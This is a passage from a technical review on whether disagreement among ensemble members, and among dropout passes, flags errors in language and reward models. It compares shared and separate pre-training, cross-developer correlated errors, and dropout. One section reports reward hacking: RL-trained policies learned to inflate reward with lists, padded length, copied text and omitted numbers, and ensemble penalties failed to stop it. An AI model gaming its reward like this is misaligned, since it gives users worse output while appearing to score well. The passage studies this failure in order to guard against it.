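*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found a similar lack of diversity in adapters trained for a new task, predicting brain activity. Across 15 random seeds, the adapters' weight updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.026. But the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934, and averaging over seeds gave almost no improvement. The updates were nearly orthogonal because each seed gives the adapter a different random matrix A, which barely changes in training and confines the update to its own directions. Low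 cosine similarity between LoRA updates therefore doesn't show that the adapters have learned different things.

### From branching to fine-tuning

The late-branching law can't be used to estimate how much disagreement an ordinary fine-tuned ensemble loses, because it is inaccurate when the members share nearly all their training. At b/T = 1, the members are identical copies with no further training, so the loss must be 100%, but the law gives 86%.

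Reward models fall in this range. If each of the 92,858 training comparisons in the 2022 experiment contained 2,000 bytes of text, and the 417M model had pre-trained on 200 bytes per parameter, like the byte-level models, fine-tuning would be about 0.2% of the training. The law would again give a loss of 86%, the same as with no fine-tuning.

The disagreement also has a different source. A branch starts with the same predictions as its parent and diverges because it trains on the same kind of text in a different order. The members of a reward-model ensemble start with different predictions because their final layers are random, and those in Gleave and Irving's ensembles also trained on different halves of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on a new task could therefore leave more disagreement than the branching results suggest, but it could also leave less because it is so short.

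Experiments with different data or tasks mostly show that shared pre-training keeps models close. *Diffract* (2026) trained copies of one language model on another 20 billion tokens each, using different material such as mathematics or code, and then averaged the weights of pairs. When the copies had shared only 20 billion tokens of pre-training, half their total, the averaged models scored lower on mathematics than a straight line between the two copies' scores would predict. After 4 trillion shared tokens, 99.5% of the total, they scored higher than predicted. Successful averaging suggests that the copies stayed close in a useful sense, but it doesn't measure how much they disagreed.

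Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, report that the members of ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin and have limited diversity. Members that left the basin lost the benefits of pre-training, and the ensemble got worse. This is close to the trade-off that Gleave and Irving had conjectured. For reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found more diversity in ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately than in those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

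But longer pre-training does not always bring fine-tuned copies closer together. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made a small change to the weights of one of two identical copies and trained both in the same way. They fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two language-inference tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the largest loss barriers between them. OLMo, a larger language model, was also less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems after longer pre-training. The researchers suggest that long pre-training can make a model brittle. A law based only on the shared fraction of training would not account for this effect.

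### Less disagreement and worse ranking

The 2022 conjecture is that shared pre-training makes the members similar, and that this similarity makes their disagreement a poor guide to error. The branching results support the first claim, at least for models that continue to predict the same kind of text, but they do not test the second, because a smaller spread can rank inputs just as well as a larger one.

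Suppose independent models disagree on three passages, and late branching removes 70% of the average disagreement in one of two ways:

| Passage | Error | Independent disagreement | Branches, if the loss is even | Branches, if the loss is uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax law | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Weather | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

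If sharing reduces the disagreement on every passage by the same factor, the order stays the same and the Spearman correlation with error remains 1. Multiplying by a constant would restore the original values. In the uneven case, the members inherited the same mistakes about tax law, so they disagree least where the error is largest. The correlation falls to −0.5, and rescaling the disagreement wouldn't change it. The average spread is 0.018 in both cases, so we can't use the late-branching law to tell them apart.

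Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran the ranking test only on separately trained models. Repeating it on branched pairs would show whether sharing training makes the ranking worse. Larger models would be a better place to look for the effect, because in the byte-level models even the spread of separately trained members ranked errors less well than entropy did.

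## Ensembles built from several pre-trained models

Eisenstein and colleagues compared fine-tuned and pre-train ensembles. Their comparison is the most direct later test of the 2022 conjecture, but they measured resistance to reward hacking, not how well disagreement tracks error.

### Five pre-trainings of T5

The researchers pre-trained T5 from scratch on C4 at three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained five models of each size, each with a different random seed. The seed determined the model's initial weights and which sample of C4 it was trained on, since no run used the whole corpus.

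They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

- TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving also used.
- Helpfulness, which asks for the better reply in a conversation with a digital assistant.
- XSum/NLI, which asks whether a summary of a news article is consistent with the article.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out examples similar to the training data. For TL;DR at the largest model size, their mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more when used to choose among new responses.

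### Overrated choices

Best-of-n selection keeps whichever of n responses has the highest reward, so a reward model tends to overrate its own choice. Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score the same choices. With 64 summaries per post on TL;DR, the average rewards were:

| Size | Reward model that chose | Others with the same pre-training | Others with a different pre-training |
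| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models with the same pre-training overrated each other's choices. Gleave and Irving suspected this kind of shared error, which an ensemble fine-tuned from one pre-trained model would not reveal.

The table also roughly measures where the errors come from. In the earlier notation, a member's error is b + p + t, where p comes from random variation in pre-training and t from random variation in fine-tuning. The drop from the first column of rewards to the second reflects t, and the drop from the second to the third reflects p. At 220 million parameters, p accounts for 73% of the total drop, but at 3 billion it accounts for only 53%. On Helpfulness, with 32 replies per prompt, the figures are 64% and 41%. Shared pre-training may matter less, relative to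 variation in fine-tuning, as reward models grow, though three sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend. The table does not measure b, the error that all the reward models share.

The researchers also counted how often two reward models chose the same response:

| Size | TL;DR, same pre-training | TL;DR, different | Helpfulness, same pre-training | Helpfulness, different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
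| 220 million | 59% | 30% | 55% | 32% |
| 770 million | 55% | 26% | 51% | 32% |
| 3 billion | 43% | 26% | 47% | 35% |

Two reward models choosing at random would agree on the best response 1.6% of the time on TL;DR and 3.1% on Helpfulness. At 3 billion parameters on TL;DR, fine-tuned copies of one model disagreed about the best summary 57% of the time, about three quarters of the 74% rate for separately pre-trained models. This ratio isn't comparable to the 14% that the late-branching law would give, because a tiny difference in reward can change which of two nearly tied summaries ranks first.

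As reinforcement learning changed the language model, the reward models' rankings of its outputs agreed less, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. Agreement was lower between reward models with different pre-trainings than between those that shared one, so separate pre-training adds disagreement on unfamiliar text.

### Pre-train and fine-tuned ensembles compared

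Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and averaged their rewards. They measured each ensemble by its win rate, the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the original language model. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, judged the responses.

| Task and size | Single reward model | Fine-tuned ensemble | Pre-train ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
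| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pre-train ensemble performed best in every row. The fine-tuned ensemble's improvement over a single model was about 40% of the pre-train ensemble's on TL;DR, and between 50% and 70% on Helpfulness. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on XSum/NLI, the two kinds of ensemble differed little.

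T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the test at the largest size with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single reward models. The advantage of separate pre-training was statistically significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

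These win rates don't depend on disagreement being informative, because a plain average ignores it. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their average does use disagreement, but at the largest size it lowered the pre-train ensembles' win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on TL;DR and from 81.6% to 79.7% on Helpfulness. Only the smallest models on TL;DR gained noticeably, from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit of ensembling therefore came from averaging out the members' separate mistakes. Subtracting a smaller multiple of the standard deviation might have worked better, but the experiment gives little evidence that even a pre-train ensemble's disagreement identified the responses it had overrated.

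Separate pre-training helped more clearly in reinforcement learning. On TL;DR, the researchers weakened the penalty on drifting from the original model from 0.03 to 0.01, which lets the language model pursue reward more aggressively. With 770-million-parameter reward models, T5-XXL's average reward for the resulting summaries changed as follows:

| | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
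| Single reward model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned ensemble | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pre-train ensemble | 1.85 | 2.04 |

More optimisation made the summaries worse in the first two cases, which is reward hacking, but improved them in the third. The summaries got worse in all three cases at 220 million parameters and improved in all three at 3 billion. These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues (2023), who used artificial preference labels.

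### Mistakes that survive a new seed

Even the pre-train ensembles were open to reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had changed the language models' outputs, and found several that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- On Helpfulness, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% were.
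- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the post.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers. A summary that asserts less has less to get wrong.

A new seed changes p and t but not b. The five T5 models were pre-trained on different pages, but all the pages came from C4, so the models shared its gaps. All the reward models for a task also learned from the same human choices. In the TL;DR data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, so any model that fits those choices will tend to learn that longer is better.

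The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about as common in the rejected replies as in the preferred ones. It could come from pre-training, or from something that tends to accompany lists.

A simple example shows why discounting for disagreement does not stop such a hack. Suppose three members have learned that each extra 100 characters is worth 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points. Their average is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.08. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.92 points per 100 characters, so the language model still gains by writing more. In general, if the slopes have mean m and standard deviation s, the discounted reward for length L is

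(m − s) × L.

This keeps rising with L as long as m is larger than s. The members disagree more about very long summaries, but the average reward grows just as fast. The discount would work only if some members had a slope near zero or negative, which is unlikely when they all learned the slope from the same comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but reinforcement learning can push text far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that account for how far an input is from the training data.

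### Other ways to vary pre-training

A developer can also vary the data or the size of the pre-trained models. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compared these options for image classifiers on 19 tasks. Each task had only 1,000 training images, so pre-training mattered a great deal.

Their main pool contained 15 general networks that differed in their pre-training seed, and 244 specialists, each pre-trained on one branch of a large labelled collection, such as animals or food. For each task they ranked the pre-trained networks by a cheap test, fine-tuned the best 15 with four learning-rate schedules each, and then added networks to the ensemble one at a time for as long as this helped. The mean accuracies were:

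| Source of variety | All tasks | Tasks with natural images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (single network) | 70.6% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning settings | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Pre-training seed | 76.5% | 81.3% |
| Specialised pre-training data | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Specialised data and three network sizes | 76.8% | 82.2% |

Fine-tuned copies of a single network already gave most of the improvement. Moving from an ensemble with varied fine-tuning settings to one with varied pre-training seeds added 0.9 percentage points. This is the fairest measure of what separate pre-training adds, because both ensembles used several learning-rate schedules. Pre-training on specialised data did no better than new seeds overall, though it helped with natural images, which made up most of the pre-training collection. Mixing model sizes added 0.4 points to the ensemble of specialised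 models, which is within the margin of error.

Varied pre-training had a larger advantage over varied fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles with varied pre-training were 2.2 points more accurate on versions of the ImageNet test with altered or unusual images, compared with 1.2 points on the 19 tasks. Mustafa and colleagues found the same pattern as the reward-model study, but accuracy does not measure whether the members disagreed on the inputs they were likely to get wrong.

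### Predicting error without shared pre-training

The ranking test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, which took a stronger model's predictions as the truth, gives more direct evidence on whether disagreement predicts error when members have separate pre-trainings. They fitted a straight line that predicts the members' average error from the spread, and measured the share of the variation, called R², that it explained on documents they had not used for the fit. At the largest size tested in each family, the results were:

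| Ensemble | Stronger model | R² from the spread | R² from one model's entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, three seeds, 405 million parameters | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide, three seeds, 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Delphi, three seeds, 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, about 14 billion each | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Disagreement also did better than a probe, a small predictor trained on one model's internal features. The probe scored 0.10 for Pythia and did worse than a constant guess for the others. Disagreement scored highest for the two generations of Qwen, which differ in training data and method as well as in seed.

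Comparing these ensembles' results with the square of the best correlation from the 2022 experiment, 0.13, would be misleading for several reasons. The comparison may make these ensembles seem two to four times as good.

The most technical is that the error here partly consists of the spread itself. For three members,

average member error = ⅔ × spread + error of the pooled prediction,

where the spread is the estimate for an unlimited number of members. Some correlation is therefore guaranteed, even if disagreement carries no information about the pooled prediction's mistakes. Gleave and Irving used the error of the pooled prediction, which gives no such head start. The spread is only a small part of the error in these ensembles, so this probably doesn't account for the whole result, but it makes the scores look better.

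The tasks also differ. Some tokens in ordinary text are almost certain and others have many plausible alternatives, so errors vary a lot and are easier to predict, whereas most of the summary comparisons were close. The language models also had no fine-tuning and were doing the task they were trained on. The 2022 figure is a rank correlation, while R² measures how well a straight line fits the values.

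### Models from different developers

Models from different developers differ in architecture, training method and data, so they might avoid some of the error b that repeated pre-trainings share. They may still have a lot of it in common, because developers train on much of the same public text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question:

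| Collection | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer raised agreement between two models on HELM by only about 2 percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. Based on the regression, two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. An ensemble made of the best model from each of several developers may therefore have strongly shared errors.

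Shared training may not explain all of this agreement. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and the answer key may be wrong on a few questions. Accurate models would tend to agree on those few questions because their answers are correct.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong answers that many models tend to choose. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair would make the same errors by chance, given the pair's error rates and how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. They then expressed the number of shared errors above this estimate as a fraction of the largest excess possible. The fraction averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the models' writing was. Pairs therefore shared more errors than the correction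 could explain, but far fewer than the raw figures suggest.

For an ensemble, though, the correction removes too much. If all 38 models choose the same plausible but wrong answer, the correction counts their agreement as chance, even though the ensemble's disagreement cannot reveal such an error. The raw figure is closer to what a user of the ensemble would experience.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose members that fail differently. They measured how much two models' answers to open-ended questions have in common by compressing them together with a file compressor, adjusting for how often each character appears. Excess shared errors were about half as large in the least similar pairs as in the most similar ones. Similarity in meaning predicted almost none of the variation in these errors. The relation between the compression measure and excess shared errors was modest, with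 a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

Forecasting gives higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors are equally large, the error variance of the average of K of them is

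σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K),

where σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3.

Aleatoric uncertainty can inflate the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% for every flip of a fair coin, and we define error as the forecast minus the outcome. Their errors are identical, so the correlation is 1, even though neither could have done better. The human figures would be somewhat inflated too, so this may not explain the gap, but we can't read 0.77 as the fraction of their ignorance that the models share.

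### Cross-model disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between different developers' models can still be useful even though their errors are correlated. The alternative is often to ask one model the same question many times and trust the answer if it is consistent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of hard science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a small exploratory check, GPT models also shared confident errors with two of three Claude models more often than expected by chance.

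Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combined the two signals. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from five developers, and measured how similar in meaning the answers were:

- Aleatoric score = 1 − the average similarity between one model's own answers.
- Epistemic score = the average similarity between its own answers − their average similarity to the other models' answers.

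If a model gives the same wrong date every time and the others give various other dates, its aleatoric score is 0 but its epistemic score is high. If all five models give the same wrong date every time, both scores are 0.

Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones, so the epistemic score helped identify errors that repeated sampling misses. But for deciding which questions to leave unanswered, the epistemic score alone did worse than the aleatoric score on seven of ten tasks. The sum of the two did better than either on all ten.

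The method worked best when there was only one correct answer. In summarisation, models can disagree because there are many good summaries, so disagreement is a weak sign of error. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that the epistemic score will be too low if the models share training data or architectural biases. Their main experiments used models from different developers, so they do not show how much worse five fine-tuned copies of one model would have done.

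Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes a version that needs less compute. A second model assigns probabilities to the words in the first model's answer without generating its own, and low probabilities warn that the answer may be wrong. This also fails if the second model has learned the same misconception, since it would not assign the shared mistake a low probability.

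### The cost of separate pre-training

Let P be the cost of pre-training one model and F the cost of fine-tuning it. An ensemble of K members then costs

- P + K × F with shared pre-training, and
- K × (P + F) with separate pre-training.

If fine-tuning takes 0.2% of the compute of pre-training, as in the earlier estimate for a reward model, a five-member ensemble takes 1.01P to train from one pre-trained model and 5.01P from five, where P is the compute for one pre-training run. Branching late in pre-training takes an amount in between, but the members disagree less than if they were pre-trained separately. Running the ensemble takes the same compute in every case, because each input has to pass through all five networks.

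The extra pre-training is easier to justify if the models will be used for many tasks. Mustafa and colleagues point out that a developer pre-trains the models only once and can fine-tune the same set for every new task.

A developer with a fixed compute budget could pre-train several smaller models instead of one large one, as Gleave and Irving suggested. When model size and data grow in proportion, training compute rises with the square of the size. Five models trained with the same total compute as the large one would therefore each have 1/√5, or about 45%, of its parameters and training data.

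Researchers can also use public families of models that include repeated pre-trainings:

| Family | Runs per size | Parameters | Pre-training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, from Eisenstein and colleagues | 5 | 220 million to 3 billion | C4 |
| Pythia | 6–10 used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 14 to 405 million | the Pile |
| DataDecide | 3 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | C4 or Dolma |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | web text, code and mathematics |

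There are also two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters each, and an earlier set of separately pre-trained BERT models called MultiBERTs. With these models, researchers could repeat the 2022 oracle test on both kinds of ensemble without doing any pre-training. The largest have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results might not carry over to the models that leading developers use.

### One larger model instead

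The money for several pre-trainings could also buy one larger model. Abe and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argued that a larger single model can match an ensemble's performance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reach a different conclusion for very large language models. They compare two ways to double a model's parameters when the amount of training data is fixed:

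- Training a second model of N parameters and pooling the two lowers the loss by half the full spread, ½ × c × N^(−γ).
- Training one model of 2N parameters lowers it by a × (1 − 2^(−α)) × N^(−α).

Here a and c are constants, and α and γ are the rates at which the loss above the floor and the spread fall with size. Since α is larger than γ, the benefit of a larger model shrinks faster, and beyond some size the pair wins. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover:

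N* = [2a × (1 − 2^(−α)) / c]^(1/(α − γ)).

The estimates of this size are extremely uncertain. For Pythia with fixed data, the crossover lies between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide with the same total training compute, it lies between 20 billion and 750 billion. The ranges are wide because α and γ are close together. For Pythia they differ by about 0.05, so the formula raises the bracket to about the 20th power, and a 10% error in the bracket changes the estimated size almost sevenfold. Even these ranges include only the uncertainty about the loss floor.

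At the sizes they tested, most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model. In one close comparison, the researchers pooled two 371-million-parameter DataDecide models. The pair had a lower loss than a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data (0.559 against 0.565 nats per byte), but only tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data with about the same total compute. The comparison is approximate because the models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

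The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a similar comparison for reward models, although they didn't design their experiment for it:

| | Total parameters | TL;DR win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-train ensemble, 5 × 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Single model | 770 million | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Pre-train ensemble, 5 × 770 million | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
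| Single model | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The small ensemble performed worse than a single model with fewer total parameters. The larger ensemble performed about as well as the model it was compared with on TL;DR and better on Helpfulness, but it had about 28% more parameters. These results fit the prediction that ensembles become more competitive as they get larger.

Ensembles can have benefits besides a lower loss. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, but its entropy still mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and in the tests above entropy predicted error less well than disagreement between ensemble members did. The case for an ensemble is also stronger on unfamiliar material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that many ensembles already beat a single model with the same budget on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs.

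## Dropout and other noise inside one network

A developer can add random noise to a single network and treat its varying outputs as an ensemble's predictions, instead of training several networks. This takes only one pre-training run. Gleave and Irving suggested two versions as possible remedies for fine-tuned ensembles: pre-training the language model with dropout, and using hypermodels, which generate a network's weights from random numbers.

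### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, which helps to stop the network from memorising its training examples. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In the version that most software uses, the method works as follows:

1. At each training step, draw a random mask that sets each unit to zero with probability p, and divide the values of the remaining units by 1 − p to keep the average the same.
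2. Update the weights as usual. Each step trains a different thinned version of the network.
3. To make a prediction, draw T fresh masks and run the input x through the network once with each, which gives f₁(x) to f_T(x).
4. Use the average as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty:

variance ≈ noise + (1/T) Σ fₜ(x)² − ((1/T) Σ fₜ(x))².

The constant "noise" represents randomness in the outcome, or aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is the variance between passes, which serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

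The Bayesian justification for dropout starts from the posterior, the probability distribution over network weights given the training data. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a simpler distribution, sampled by taking one set of weight matrices and setting random columns to zero. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a particular probabilistic model. Each dropout mask then gives a sample from the approximate posterior.

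In one demonstration, networks were trained on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and then used to predict values far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout on, the prediction was still implausible, but it varied enough between passes to indicate that it was unreliable.

### Why the variance need not shrink with more data

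For a single linear layer with weights wⱼ and inputs xⱼ, the variance between passes is

p / (1 − p) × Σ (wⱼxⱼ)².

The number of training examples does not appear, so more data can reduce the variance only by changing the weights. Take a layer with one input and squared loss, and let θ be the slope that fits the data best. Averaged over the masks, the training loss at x is, apart from a constant,

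(θ − w)²x² + p / (1 − p) × w²x².

This is smallest at w = (1 − p)θ, which makes the variance p(1 − p)θ²x². For θ = 1 and x = 2, compare this with exact Bayesian regression in which the noise and the prior both have variance 1 and every training input is 1:

| Training examples | Exact Bayesian variance | Dropout, p = 0.1 | Dropout, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
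| 100,000 | 0.00004 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The dropout variance depends on the dropout rate the developer chose and on how heavily the prediction relies on the input. If the best slope were 0, the variance would be 0 even after only one training example.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for any network with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on its weights, repeating every training example any number of times does not change the distribution of the network's predictions. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived.

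A deep network can still learn weights that reduce the masks' effect on familiar inputs, as the carbon dioxide example suggests. Dropout variance might therefore rank inputs well even though its scale is arbitrary. Choosing the dropout rate from the data would make the scale less arbitrary, but this may not work well for large networks. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports that the best rate moves towards 0.5 in larger models because a term in the objective grows with model size. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) confirms that the measured epistemic uncertainty of a language model rises with the dropout rate.

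### Which weights the masks affect

Whether dropout can reveal errors from pre-training depends on when the developer uses it and in which layers:

| Dropout used | What the masks vary at prediction | Could errors from pre-training appear as disagreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout pre-training and fine-tuning | Units in every layer, and so the weights attached to them | Some, if the thinned networks learned different things from the text |
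| In all layers, but only in fine-tuning | The same units and weights, but pre-training never prepared them for masks | Some, but mixed with damage that the masks do to the features |
| Only before the last layer | Which features the head uses | Not if the features lack the relevant information |

Dropout throughout pre-training comes closest to a pre-train ensemble, because every thinned network has had some training on the text. But the thinned networks are far from independent, because they share one set of weights, one random initialization and one corpus. At a dropout rate of 0.1, two random masks both keep 81% of the units on average. If the corpus contains little about tax law, none of the thinned networks will have learned much about it.

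Even when dropout is first introduced in fine-tuning, the masks disturb what the model learned in pre-training, so the outputs may vary on inputs where that knowledge is fragile. This variation shows how much the answer depends on particular units. It doesn't show how the answer would differ across the other models that pre-training could have produced, and a mistake that many units encode in the same way could appear under every mask.

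Dropout before the last layer is the fixed-feature case again. In the earlier example, the true and the false summary of the tax dispute had the same three features. Any mask on those features gives both summaries the same reward, so every pass predicts that 50% of readers will prefer each. (The developer has to use the same mask for both summaries, or even identical texts would get different rewards.)

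### Tests on language models

Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022), in *BayesFormer*, come close to testing Gleave and Irving's pre-training proposal. They changed where a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, applies its masks, and pre-trained the new design on 16 gigabytes of text. They also ran an active-learning test on judging whether sentences are grammatical:

1. Fine-tune on a random 10% of the labelled sentences.
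2. Score each remaining sentence by the disagreement between 11 masked passes.
3. Label the highest-scoring sentences in a single batch and fine-tune on them.

With few labels, the new masks beat both ordinary dropout and random choice by more than 4 points on a 100-point correlation scale, but the advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew. According to the paper, the runs in this test started from the same pre-trained RoBERTa checkpoint and included no model pre-trained without dropout. The result therefore favours one arrangement of masks over another but provides little evidence about what dropout in pre-training adds.

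Masks can also make the predictions worse. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 models with about 4 to 355 million parameters on 800 true-or-false items. Leaving dropout on at a rate of 0.1 made 10 of them less accurate. The worst fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. They scored each of the 100 passes separately, which probably exaggerates the damage, since Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the passes. They measured how much accuracy varied between passes but not whether the variance was higher on wrong answers, so their results don't show how informative the disagreement between passes was. *RewardUQ* includes a dropout method in its comparison of reward models.

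### Dropout in current pre-training

Most recent open language models seem to have been pre-trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline in dropout rates from 0.5 in the original work on dropout, to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, to none reported for LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. These sources don't cover the leading closed models of 2026.

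Developers stopped using dropout because large models usually see each piece of text only once and so have little chance to memorise it. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested a dropout rate of zero for the first pass over the data, to be raised only if training continued for more passes.

Liu and colleagues tested how dropout during pre-training affects performance by training BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. Without dropout, all the models had lower loss, the Pythia models did better on grammar, and BERT did better after fine-tuning on question answering and very slightly better on language inference. A rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, but even dropout confined to the first 35% of training made the models worse. Gleave and Irving's proposal would therefore give a developer a somewhat weaker model,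 with uncertainty estimates of unknown quality.

Adding dropout after pre-training can also lower accuracy. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) notes that LLaMA models have no dropout layers, so the Bayesian justification for dropout does not naturally extend to them. Randomly dropping 1% of the outputs of some upper layers at prediction time reduced accuracy on a common-sense test from 70.1% to 67.5%. Adding a little random noise to the activations instead gave an accuracy of 70.8%.

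Noise in pre-training might become worthwhile if developers run short of text and have to repeat it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that randomly varying how text was split into tokens lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte when the model saw the data 16 times. This result supports adding noise in general, but it doesn't show that dropout would help, because the method doesn't switch off any of the network's units as dropout does.

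Liu and colleagues released their models, so researchers could test the 2022 proposal more cleanly. They could fine-tune one BERT pre-trained with dropout and one pre-trained without it, apply the same dropout masks to both, and compare how well the variance tracks error.

### Hypermodels

In a linear hypermodel, the weights of the network are

θ(z) = a + Bz,

where z is a short list of random numbers, and training adjusts the vector a and the matrix B. Every draw of z produces a complete network, so one hypermodel can supply any number of ensemble members.

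Gleave and Irving thought hypermodels promising because their correlation was still rising at 42 ensemble members, and a hypermodel could approximate an ensemble of thousands in much less memory. A thousand copies of their 417M model would need 417 billion weights. A hypermodel that takes ten random numbers as input would need 11 × 417 million, or about 4.6 billion.

But its members can differ only along the ten directions given by the columns of B, no matter how many members a developer draws. Gleave and Irving also warned that if hypermodel samples stayed close to one pre-trained model, they would lack diversity, as ensemble members do.

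### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network is any network whose output f(x, z) depends on a random index z as well as the input x. The variation in the output as z changes represents epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary ensembles are an example, where z selects the member, and so is Monte Carlo dropout, where z is the dropout mask.

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, presented a design called an epinet as an answer to the failed active-learning test. Irving was one of the authors. An epinet is a small network that they attached to BERT:

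f(x, z) = μ(x) + [h(φ(x), z) + λh_P(φ(x), z)] · z.

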